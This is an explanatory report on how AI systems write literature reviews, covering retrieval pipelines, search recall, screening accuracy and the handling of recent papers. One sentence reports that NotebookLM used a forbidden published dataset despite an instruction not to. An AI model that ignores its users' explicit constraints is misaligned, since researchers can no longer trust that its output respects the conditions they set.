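# How well automated systems write scholarly literature reviews, and where they fail

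## What these systems do, from topic to finished review

A literature review gathers, organises and assesses the published work on a topic. Researchers read reviews to learn about an unfamiliar field or catch up on one they have neglected. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *LitReview Arena* that a review affects how readers sort a field's methods, which findings they treat as settled and which gaps they think are worth working on. Computer scientists call literature reviews "surveys", so many of the programs that write them have "survey" in their names.

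Since 2024, programs that run on large language models have produced whole reviews. The user types in a topic and gets back a long document with headings, citations and a reference list. These programs are attractive because writing a review by hand takes weeks to months, according to *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the number of new papers is growing quickly. *SurveyWeave* counted new papers in four categories of arXiv, the open repository where most computer scientists post their work, and found that the weekly average rose from 580 in the first seven months of 2023 to 1,377 in the same months of 2026.

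Attempts to automate literature reviews predate current models. *Automatic generation of reviews of scientific papers* (Nikiforovskaya, Kapralov and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for biology and medicine that used citation links to pick the key papers on a query, then copied from each paper the sentence that most resembled a sentence in a review. The output was a table of quotations. Because every word was copied, the tool could not garble a source, but the table did not read like a review. Today's systems write their own sentences, so the result is readable, but they can garble their sources.

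### Narrative and systematic reviews

A systematic review answers a specific research question by collecting all the evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance. The *Introduction* to the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces reviews of health evidence, stresses that reviewers write their methods in a protocol before they begin (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). The protocol for a drug review would specify the eligible patients, treatment, comparison and types of study. *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* names these criteria as one of the features that separate a systematic review from a narrative one (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers must also report what they did in enough detail for others to replicate or update the work, according to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the standard reporting checklist.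 A full Cochrane review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

A narrative review carries no such obligations, and people disagree about how much of a defect that is. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* defines it as an expert's subjective overview of selected literature, with no criteria set beforehand. *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* objects to any suggestion that narrative reviews are careless, arguing that they exist to interpret, criticise and develop theory, and may well involve systematic searches too. Readers of a narrative review usually have to trust the author's judgement about what to leave out, whereas in a systematic review they can look up why a study is missing.

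Systems that write whole reviews from a topic mostly write narrative reviews. The user supplies no eligibility criteria, and similarity scores and the model's choices determine which papers are selected. Software for systematic reviews tends to do a narrower job. For instance, ASReview, which *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists, helps human reviewers screen candidate papers with less manual work.

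### The machinery

A language model is a program trained on a very large quantity of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge of the literature comes from training, which stops at a date called the training cut-off, so it doesn't include papers that appeared later. *AutoSurvey2* (Wu, Chia and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to let a model write a review from memory, since the references may be out of date or may not exist.

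The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model writes, the program searches a collection of papers, pastes what it finds into the model's input and instructs the model to write from that. Kong and colleagues write that this reduces invention but does not ensure that the search picked the right sources or that the model represents them faithfully.

Most of the early systems search by embedding. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. In AutoSurvey2, each paper's abstract becomes a vector of 768 numbers, which the program stores. When a user enters a topic, the program turns the topic into a vector as well and scores every paper by the cosine of the angle between the two:

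similarity = (topic · paper) / (|topic| × |paper|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. The score approaches 1 as the two directions approach each other, and the program keeps the papers with the highest scores. This can find a paper on "automobiles" for someone who asked about "cars", which an exact-word search would miss. However, the score measures only similarity of subject, not the quality of the paper.

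A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In 2024 the leading models accepted more than 100,000 tokens of input but wrote fewer than 8,000 at a time, while a long review runs to tens of thousands. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the limited window as a reason for not writing a review from hundreds of papers in one pass. The systems therefore split the job into pieces.

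Finally, someone has to evaluate the review. Many developers use a model judge, a language model that scores a review against a written scale or picks the better of two. Experts are slower and cost more, but some researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, use them.

### AutoSurvey, step by step

The simplest case to follow is the system that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSurvey*, published.

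**Retrieval.** The program takes a topic, such as "hallucination in large language models", and searches a database of 530,000 computer science papers from arXiv. It compares the topic's vector with the vector of every title and abstract, then returns the 1,200 closest papers.

**Outline.** The abstracts of those 1,200 papers are too many for the model to read at once, so the program splits them at random into batches of about 30,000 tokens. The model drafts an outline from each batch, then merges the drafts into a single outline of eight sections with their subsections, each with a short description of what belongs in it. The merging step uses only the draft outlines, so the model never plans the review from all 1,200 abstracts at once.

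**Drafting.** The program searches the whole database again, using each subsection's description as the query, and retrieves 60 papers per subsection. The model receives up to the first 1,500 tokens of each paper's main text, or as many as 90,000 tokens per subsection. For many papers, that excerpt will cover little more than the introduction. The model then writes the subsection, putting a paper's title in square brackets wherever it cites one. The program drafts the subsections in parallel, which accounts for its speed but also means that the model writes each one without having seen the text of the one before.

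**Refinement.** The model revises the drafts in two kinds of pass. In the citation check, it receives a subsection and the same papers, and corrects or deletes any citation that does not support its sentence. In the coherence pass, it receives a subsection with its neighbours on either side and smooths the transitions, with strict instructions not to change the citations. The result is one merged document.

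The program also matches every bracketed title to the most similar title in the database, so every reference points to a real paper. That paper can still be the wrong one if the model reproduced a title from its training inaccurately.

AutoSurvey runs the whole process twice, and language models judge which of the two reviews is better. To produce a 32,000-token review, it reads about three million tokens and writes about 113,000, including outlines, first drafts and corrected versions.

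In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a machine speed of 73.59 reviews an hour at a length of 64,000 tokens, against 0.07 an hour for human authors. The machine is faster on any assumptions, but nobody measured the thousandfold ratio. The machine's figure comes from timing the calls to the model and works out at one review every 49 seconds, although the same paper elsewhere gives three minutes. The human figure comes from a formula, which assumes that ten experts prepare for five hours, write 2,000 tokens an hour each, and then revise for half as long as they wrote. For 64,000 tokens that makes 5 + 3.2 + 1.6 = 9.8 hours, or about 0.10 reviews an hour, so the published 0.07 does not follow from the stated inputs. A bigger problem is the assumption that ten people can learn a field's literature in five hours. Human authors are surely slower than the formula allows.

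### Four families of systems

AutoSurvey searches, outlines and writes in a fixed order and does not return to an earlier stage. Several later systems keep that order and improve the individual stages. AutoSurvey2 plans its outline from 1,500 papers, then finds 20 for each section and analyses five of those closely. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) objected in *SurveyX* that AutoSurvey could search only an offline database, and added a live search through Google Scholar. SurveyX starts from a few keywords and keeps adding new ones until it has collected 1,000 papers. It filters these by embedding similarity, then uses a language model to assess their relevance. It condenses each paper into structured notes before writing the text, and adds figures and tables afterwards.

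In an agentic system, the model decides the next step and can return to earlier stages, for example to search again when a section looks thin or to rework the outline. Many such systems divide the work among several agents, which are instances of a language model with different instructions and tools, so that one drafts while another criticises. Kong and colleagues see the coordination of many steps as both the strength of this approach and its main danger, because a bad search or a bad self-criticism affects everything after it.

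Deep research agents are general commercial products, sold by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity among others, that run many web searches and then write a cited report. Kong and colleagues summarise the method as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Unlike the dedicated review systems, these products take any question. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a report draws on dozens of web pages, while a review may draw on hundreds or thousands of papers and has to exclude neighbouring topics that share its vocabulary. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) makes a similar distinction and classes Claude Science, a research workbench that combines literature analysis with scientific tools, as a general system.

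General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are built to write and run software, but they can also handle files and search the web, so they can do other long jobs. Zhang and colleagues simply prompted Codex to search the web and write a review, to test whether a strong general agent already makes specialized systems unnecessary. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), both agents wrote scientific papers with very little scaffolding, which returned the error message to the agent for correction when the document failed to compile.

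Researchers classify these systems differently. *SurveyLens* (2026) compares seven dedicated systems with two deep research agents and two ordinary language models from the same vendors, and has no separate class for coding agents. Zhao and colleagues group GPT-5.2 with the deep research products as "agentic". A result for "AI-written reviews" can therefore refer to very different software, and a finding about a 2024 pipeline may not apply to a coding agent from late 2026.

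### How a missed paper stays missing

In an invented example, a doctoral student asks a fixed pipeline for a review of software that detects machine-written text. The database holds one paper showing that light rewording defeats the leading detectors, but its abstract uses the phrase "stylometric classifiers under lexical perturbation", so its vector lies some way from the topic's. The paper ranks 1,350th, and the system keeps only the top 1,200. The outline step receives no abstract about evasion and plans no section on it. The drafting step receives papers that report high detection rates and summarises them accurately. The citation check compares each sentence with the papers supplied and finds nothing to correct. A model judge then gives good marks to a fluent text with a reference for every claim. The student comes away believing that the detectors work, even though no step after the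 search made a mistake.

Kong and colleagues say such an omission "propagates silently". AutoSurvey partly guards against this by searching the full database again for each subsection, which could recover the missed paper. But the second search uses descriptions from the outline, which was based on the first search, so it tends to look for the same topics again. Neither search can find a paper that is not in the database.

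Agentic systems can return to earlier stages, and Zhang and colleagues sort them by how far back they can go. IterSurvey alternates between searching and revising its outline, so it could still add the lost paper until writing starts, when the outline becomes fixed. FIKSurvey reviews and repairs the draft without changing the collection of papers or the outline. In SciSage, a reviewing agent can request more papers but cannot revise the outline, so the lost paper might be found but not fit into any section. SurveyWeave, their own system, can also change the papers and the outline when it finds a problem during writing. Even then, an agent has to suspect that a discussion of evasion is missing from a draft that never mentions it.

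## Searching for papers: what is found and what stays out of reach

Recall is the share of the papers belonging in a review that a search finds, and precision is the share of the papers it returns that belong. If 100 papers belong in a review and a search returns 80, of which 40 belong, recall is 40% and precision is 50%. A reader can estimate precision by reading the results. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a complete list of the papers that belong, and people usually search because they don't have one.

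### From a topic to a list of papers

SurveyWeave, the agentic system from November 2026, has an unusually well documented search. Zhang and colleagues built a database of 294,043 AI papers dated from 2023 to September 2026, most of them from four arXiv categories, and froze it before the first run. The user supplies a topic name and a one-sentence description.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes two kinds of query for the topic. The first kind is a description in ordinary language. The model writes three or four of these, and for each one the program retrieves the 1,500 papers with the most similar embeddings. The second kind is a keyword query, with one to three exact phrases that must all appear in the title or abstract. The model writes four to eight of these, and the exact phrases help separate related topics that embeddings don't distinguish well.

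That leaves seven to twelve ranked lists, which the program merges by a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each paper collects points from every list it appears in:

score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + the paper's rank in that list)

A paper that ranks 50th in two lists scores 2/110, or about 0.018, while one that ranks first in one list and appears in no other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula therefore favours papers that several queries return.

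The merged list still contains many papers on related topics. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a review on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, which draws on images as well as text. The list for such a review could fill up with papers on the text-only kind. A language model can tell the two apart, but asking it about tens of thousands of papers is expensive, so the program uses its answers on about 500 papers to train cheaper classifiers. GPT-6 Luna labels the top 200 query results and 200 random ones. The program then uses these labels to fit two logistic regressions, simple statistical models that turn a paper's features into a probability of relevance. One uses the words of the title and abstract, the other uses the abstract's embedding, and the paper's score is the average of the two probabilities. The program scores the whole database this way, has GPT-6 Luna label the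 100 highest-scoring papers that no query returned, and fits the regressions again.

GPT-6 Luna then works through the papers in batches of 100, taking the query results first and then the rest of the database, in order of score. A paper counts as relevant only if it advances the topic rather than using it as a tool for something else, and the model must identify sentences in the abstract that show this. The search stops after two consecutive batches in which under 4% of the papers are relevant, or after 30,000 papers. The first four batches cannot trigger the stop. Across 36 topics, the model judged 5,392 papers on average and kept 1,187.

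To add background, the program looks at what the kept papers cite. It ranks the cited papers by how many of the kept papers cite them and adds at most 16 × √n of them, where n is the number of kept papers. For 1,187 kept papers the limit is 552, of which at most 250 can come from outside the database. Since the database begins in 2023, earlier papers get in mainly this way.

The stopping rule saves money, but it relies on the ranking. A relevant paper with unusual vocabulary may rank thousands of places below the point where the model stops. As a safeguard, the model also judges up to 100 random unread papers. This safeguard is weak because, if 300 of about 289,000 unread papers were relevant, a random hundred would include at least one of them only about one time in ten.

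Search results also depend heavily on how the model words its queries. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports the recall of model-written search strategies for 81 published systematic reviews, measured as the share of each review's included studies that the strategy retrieved. Average recall was 0.62, but 35 strategies retrieved every included study and 18 retrieved none. A better prompt for the first step, which breaks the question into patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, raised average recall to 0.87 for the same reviews and reduced the number of strategies that retrieved none to three.

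Model-written searches can do well in medicine. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites results for TrialMind, a system for clinical evidence, whose searches reached a recall of 0.71 to 0.83 on the 2,220 studies in 100 published reviews. The human-written searches reached only 0.14 to 0.23, but they can hardly represent a full expert search, since the human reviewers had somehow found all 2,220 studies.

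Following references finds papers that keyword searches miss. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a program that reads a whole paper and then expands its bibliography, reference by reference, has about ten times the recall of a plain keyword search. However, the program has an advantage because it starts with a bibliography, which a user who types in a topic doesn't have.

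According to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), someone who asks a commercial chatbot for relevant papers has little or no insight into how it selects and rates them, and the results tend to leave out books, chapters and older literature.

### A search for 102 known articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had a complete list of relevant articles, which most evaluations lack. Their subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025 of how scientists use the term, Schultz and two co-authors had searched for the exact phrase in Google Scholar, Web of Science (a subscription index of journal articles) and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies. They collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023.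 Four are about the plume itself, 14 make it integral to their argument, and 84 mention it in passing.

In late July and early August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the same prompt to three deep research agents and two coding agents. They instructed the agents to search specified databases for peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase, provide evidence that it appears in each article, and prioritize finding as many articles as possible. They ran each tool on its maker's entry-level paid plan, with reasoning effort set to maximum where that was adjustable. They counted only articles named in the tool's report.

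| Tool | Underlying model | Found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude, web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Together, the five tools found 57 different articles, and none of them named the other 45. The tools may have found a few more, because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran a search with a sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, but discarded the result because the tool used the published dataset behind the 2025 review despite an instruction not to.

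This is a harsher test than writing an ordinary review, because most of the 102 articles barely discuss the plume and a reader would not miss many of them. It is more worrying that each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially. One of the four articles about the plume itself did not appear in any of the five tools' results.

The share of articles found also varied widely by journal. The tools found 10 of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals, which are free to read a year after publication, but only 13 of the 35 in *Weather*, a magazine-style title published by Wiley. They found recent articles more often than older ones.

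### What a library login changed

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran each of the two coding agents twice with the same prompt. For one run, they cleared the browser's cookies so that the agent had no university session. For the other, Al Kalbani first signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. With the sign-in, Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79.

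Subscriptions explain part of this. Neither agent could use Web of Science without a subscription. Most of the gain from subscription access came from Wiley's journals, where Codex's total rose from 21 to 53 of 62 articles and Claude Code's from 12 to 53.

Some websites also block automated programs, whether or not the articles are free. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and interrupted Claude Code after 15 results. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code entirely, so before the login it found none of the society's 11 articles. The site did not block Codex, which found 8 of them.

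Other articles are online only as scanned images, with no text in which a search could match the phrase. Wiley offers *Weather* articles from before about 2005 this way. The five tools found 2 of those 11 articles, compared with 7 of the 11 from the same years in other journals.

Finally, an index may not include the body of the article, and logging in does not make that text searchable. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches the full text. SurveyWeave's queries are similarly limited to titles and abstracts. This does little harm to most reviews, because a paper about a topic normally names it in the abstract. It matters when the reviewer wants something that abstracts leave out, such as a particular instrument or a side result.

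In the login test, signing in gave the agents subscription access and also got them past sites that had blocked them. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show how much each contributed. Each agent also ran only once under each condition, on one topic. Still, Codex's lead over Claude Code fell from 27 articles before the login to 3 after it, so most of that lead probably came from which sites each agent could access. This casts doubt on whether the underlying models explain why the two tools that run on GPT-5.6 Sol do well in the table and the two on Claude Opus 5 do badly.

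### Screening, where the model gets the list

Systematic reviews separate searching from screening. Reviewers first gather every record that might be relevant, then read titles and abstracts to exclude most of them. People spend about 89 seconds on each paper, according to Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, so screening 5,000 records takes about 124 hours. A model that takes over screening is given the titles and abstracts, so paywalls and blocked websites don't affect its results, which depend on whether it recognises the relevant papers.

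Medical researchers report two figures for this:

sensitivity = relevant records kept / all relevant records

specificity = irrelevant records discarded / all irrelevant records

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Reviewers care about it most because they can remove an irrelevant paper later but won't see a relevant one again once they discard it.

The best-known strong result comes from otto-SR, a system that screens records, extracts data and rates the risk of bias in studies. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level human researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews, taking the original reviews' final decisions as correct. otto-SR identified 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity), while the humans identified 81.7%. Both excluded nearly the same share of irrelevant records (their specificity), 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1%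 for the humans. With this many records, otto-SR's specificity still leaves up to 680 irrelevant ones for someone to remove.

otto-SR then reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which involved 146,276 records. Cao (2026), who presented the work under the same title at a conference, says that this took two days. The median number of studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had 64. Some of the extra 50 may simply be newer than the original reviews.

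Other medical results are similar. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* covers five medical and economic reviews in which Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each kept at least 90% of the relevant studies, while Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. Those percentages are based on small numbers. One review had only 20 eligible studies, so missing a single study lowers the percentage by five points. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on human screening decisions from one review, and it kept 91% of the relevant studies and discarded 86% of the rest.

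The results for software engineering look very different. Huotala and colleagues tested models on 34,528 papers that earlier reviewers had sorted by hand, 4,197 of them relevant. Seven older models discarded 47% of the relevant papers on average, and two newer ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, discarded 51%. The team also tried six more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a 5% sample. The new generation's average score was only slightly higher than the old one's, at 0.365 against 0.347, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

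According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening, the same model that Huotala and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 kept 97% of the relevant papers in otto-SR, but only 63% of the relevant software engineering papers in the test by Huotala and colleagues. The difference must come from the field, the criteria or the way the developers used the model.

Medical reviews usually have precise selection criteria, while software engineering reviews often have vaguer ones, including some that can't be judged from a title or abstract. This may explain part of the difference in recall, but when Huotala and colleagues clarified the criteria of seven reviews, recall improved only slightly. Models can also miss many relevant papers in medical reviews. The same paper cites a 2026 test by Behrouzian and colleagues on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews, in which GPT-5.1's recall ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.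 It is not clear why otto-SR performs well, and it would be sensible to test any screening model on a sample from one's own review before relying on it.

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on records for a review about automating literature reviews. Prompts that specified what to include and exclude scored 28.8% higher than a generic prompt on a combined measure of precision and recall that gives recall more weight. When several models voted, the most cautious voting rule reached perfect recall with a precision of 0.275 and cut the human workload by about 90%.

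The perfect recall was measured on fewer than 52 relevant papers. When Zabaleta and Lin applied the rule to the other 40,981 records, the models discarded 36,816 of them. A manual check of 500 of the discards found two relevant papers, or 0.4%. If that rate holds throughout, the models lost about 147 relevant papers. The review had 1,819 relevant papers after this stage, so recall was closer to 93%. An estimate based on two papers is uncertain, but 93% is more believable than 100%, and it is still better than the human researchers' recall in the otto-SR comparison.

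These results are relevant to systems that write whole reviews, because SurveyWeave also screens papers, in batches of 100. Its model works from a one-sentence topic description rather than a protocol, and in computer science rather than medicine. These conditions are closer to those in which models discarded half of the relevant papers, although requiring the model to cite supporting sentences may make its screening better or worse.

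### When the papers are free to read

In meteorology, lack of access explains most of the articles the agents missed. The login cut Codex's missing articles from 60 to 20 and Claude Code's from 87 to 23. But recall is lower in computer science, even though most papers there are free on arXiv, so access is not the only problem.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited reviews about language models. The agents had to find the papers that the human authors had sorted into categories, about 53 per review. OpenAI's o3 found the most, 20.92%, and Doubao found the fewest, 3.15%. Even for the most precise agent, only 29.35% of the papers it listed were among those it had to find. In a later test, three current agents found at most 25.14%, and the improvement came mainly from listing more papers.

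Part of the shortfall comes from measuring agents against the reference lists of human reviews. Two experts would not choose the same 53 papers, and *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* argues that human reference lists are not a ground truth, because authors also cite papers for reasons other than topic, such as crediting software. This is unlikely to explain why four out of five papers are missing. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent's list even included the human review it was supposed to match, so the agent could have found all the missing papers by following that review's references.

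*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of new research, which is harder than matching a topic. The top 100 results of the benchmark's search component contained 70% of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the other 30%. They also dropped many right papers that they had retrieved. Of the right papers in that top 100, an agent that calls search tools kept 57% in its final ranking and a deep research agent kept 48%, or roughly 40% and 34% of all the right papers. In one case, two right papers ranked first and fifth and both agents retrieved them with their first search, but the tool-calling agent kept only one and the deep research agent kept neither. In another case, both agents narrowed their follow-up searches to a subtopic and missed right papers, and the deep research agent left the one it did retrieve out of its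 ranking.

More searching does not help an agent that is looking in the wrong place. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes 20 queries, out of 1,111, on which three specialised search agents all failed to find a single right paper, even though they went through 895, 613 and 408 candidates on average.

Automated systems are better at reading papers than at finding them. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) gave models 18 articles on how calcium binds to a heart protein, many of them decades old, and asked for specific measurements and the conditions under which they were taken. The three best models got 92.6% of the details right. When Romanov and colleagues asked deep research agents to find the articles as well, most of the resulting datasets diverged from the original because the agents missed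 references or made them up.

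## Very recent papers: when they are missed and when they are not

Even a paper that is free to read can be too new for a system to find, and how new depends on where the system gets its papers. A language model that writes without searching can't draw on anything published after its training cut-off. A system with its own database can cite papers up to the last update. Deep research agents and coding agents search the live web, so they could cite a paper that appeared yesterday, but they tend to search for things already covered in their training data.

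### Writing from memory

The training cut-off does the most damage when a model supplies references without looking them up. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and checked whether each reference was real. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Vendors released these models between December 2024 and September 2025, so most papers from 2025 came out too late for training. The models made up recent-looking papers instead of listing only papers from earlier years.

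Turning on online search did not consistently reduce the share of invalid references, which suggests that a search tool helps little if the model still writes references from memory.

A system like AutoSurvey avoids most of this problem by matching every reference to a paper in its database, but it cannot cite papers that the database lacks.

### Databases that stop at a date

AutoSurvey2 draws on a stored database of papers that someone has to update, so its reviews are only as current as the last update. Wu and colleagues nevertheless promise "real-time retrieval of recent publications". To build the database, the system downloads a snapshot of arXiv's records and keeps the papers in five AI and machine learning categories. Each update adds the papers whose identifiers are not yet there. The system also queries DBLP, a computer science bibliography, but only to replace references to preprints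 with references to the published versions.

In a busy field, a database misses many papers after even a short delay. SurveyWeave counts 1,377 new papers a week, and at that rate a database two months out of date lacks about 12,000.

Search indexes that do update themselves can also lag behind publication. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, propose a measure of this:

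coverage gap = (papers now available − papers in the index) / papers in the index

Wu and Yang recommend refreshing the index when the gap reaches 3% and at least 80% of the indexed papers count as old, or when new papers arrive at more than three times the usual weekly rate. If an index holds 1,000,000 papers and another 30,000 are waiting to be added, the gap is only 3%, but those 30,000 may include nearly everything from the past month. They could not test whether refreshing improves search results, because the relevant papers for all their training queries were already available before the test period began.

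Live search looks like the obvious remedy for missed recent papers, and several systems have it, including SurveyX and OpenAI's Deep Research. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of whether this is enough, because it compares reviews on newer and older topics. It used 20 topics, each with a published human review, and split them by the date of that review. The ten older reviews came out between December 2020 and September 2023, and the ten newer ones between September 2023 and September 2025. A model judge scored four systems' reviews from 1 to 5 against the human ones.

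All four systems scored lower for content on the newer topics. AutoSurvey, which uses a fixed database, fell from 4.14 to 3.92. OpenAI's Deep Research fell further, from 4.60 to 4.24, although it was the one that searched the live web. If stale databases were the main cause of the drop, Deep Research should have lost the least.

Sun and colleagues suggest that newer topics have fewer papers to draw on and less settled frameworks. The judge may also be more familiar with older topics, or the newer human reviews may be harder to match. With ten topics in each group, the result is not strong evidence for any of these explanations, but it does suggest that live search alone won't make reviews of new topics as good as reviews of old ones.

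### Rankings that wait for citations

A new paper may be in the database but rank too low to reach the model. Many search tools and some review systems favour highly cited papers, and new papers have had little time to collect citations. A paper from last month usually has none, however good it is. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from its own collection of 34 papers. The nine from 2024 had the most citations per paper, while the 24 from 2025 had fewer so far.

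SurveyForge, one of the systems that Sun and colleagues tested, groups papers by publication date and picks the most cited in each group, so a 2026 paper competes only with papers of about the same age. This guarantees some recent papers a place, but citation counts in the newest group are so low that they are a poor guide to which papers deserve inclusion.

Search engines can also use the publication date in ranking. Wu and Yang tried this in LongEval-Sci, a shared test of search engines on a growing collection of scientific papers. The test repeats the search on three snapshots of the collection and scores the first ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant papers near the top.

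| Ranking based on | March–May 2025 | June–August 2025 | September–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in title and abstract | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Keywords in full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| Full text and publication date | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |
| Full text, date and citations | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |

Adding the date raised the score on the last snapshot from 0.153 to 0.180, and adding citation data changed nothing. The scores don't show how many of the newly found papers were recent, and Wu and Yang ran no significance tests. All the methods scored much lower on the last snapshot than on the first, so adding the date recovered only part of the loss.

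A bad date adjustment can make search results worse than having none. In Wu and Yang's development tests, one version cut the score for full-text search from 0.330 to 0.009 because it pushed weakly relevant papers to the top. Their design also gives recency less weight when a query looks like a request for a survey. That may suit a reader who wants the foundations of a field, but it would make it harder for a review system to find the latest papers.

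### Searching for what the model already knows

An agent with live search and no citation ranking can also miss new work because its training partly determines what it searches for.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require persistent web browsing. Without search tools, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The models had evidently learned many of the answers in training.

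In a second test, six models searched a fixed document collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models use search mainly to confirm their guesses and lose direction when they find no confirmation. The instructions may explain some of the drop, because without search the models were told to make their best guess, while with the standard search prompt they were told to avoid unsupported speculation.

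The search records are more direct evidence. More than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time. ScholarCatalyst's agents had a similar weakness, retrieving the right papers and then leaving them out of their rankings.

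*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 new questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. The facts come from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities. One question describes an art film by its theme of diaspora and the names of its two production companies. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Checkers removed a question if they could find older pages that could replace the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

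Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are unlikely to be simply harder to search for.

The models' scores fell by about 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but lost the least, while GLM 5.1 lost 34 points and ended up below it. So a model's score on older questions is a poor predictor of how well it finds new information.

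These questions are about general facts, not scientific papers, and all the models used the same search engine. The researchers chose facts that were both obscure and new, so the results can't separate the effects of obscurity and newness. A new paper from a famous laboratory is much easier to find than an eight-minute film, though most new papers don't come from famous laboratories. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) also builds its questions from new facts and filters out popular ones, because models can answer fixed questions from memory.

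The same habit would probably lead an agent reviewing methods for detecting machine-written text to search for the detectors it learned about in training. It would find those papers and their citations, and the results would look thorough. But the agent would find a detector introduced last month under a new name only if a broader query happened to match it or if the agent followed up a mention in another paper.

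### Evidence that older papers are harder to find

In the search for 102 articles on the Spanish plume, the tools did better with newer articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that the five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onward (78%), 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%), and two of the four from before 1995.

This does not show that the tools are good at finding very recent papers. The collection ends in 2023 and the searches were run in the summer of 2026, so even the newest article was more than two and a half years old. By then, search indexes had had time to add it and other papers to cite it, and it had probably had time to enter the models' training data. The 78% also combines the results of all five tools. Without a library login, Codex alone found 59% of the articles from 2020 onward, and Claude Code found 33%.

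The two coding agents' results before and after the login help explain the difference between periods:

| Agent | Login | Articles found from before 2000 | Articles found from 2020 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | No | 28% | 59% |
| Codex | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Code | No | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 39% | 93% |

The login almost removed the difference between older and newer articles for Codex, so age mattered mainly because older articles were harder to access. Claude Code still found far fewer of the older ones, and Al Kalbani and colleagues don't establish why.

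Romanov and colleagues also found that agents miss older work. They asked seven deep research agents to identify up to 20 articles from before 2005 on calcium binding, and even the best agent missed about half of the experts' references. They had no set of newer articles for comparison, so the misses may be due more to the general difficulty of literature searches than to the age of the papers.

### The "missing middle"

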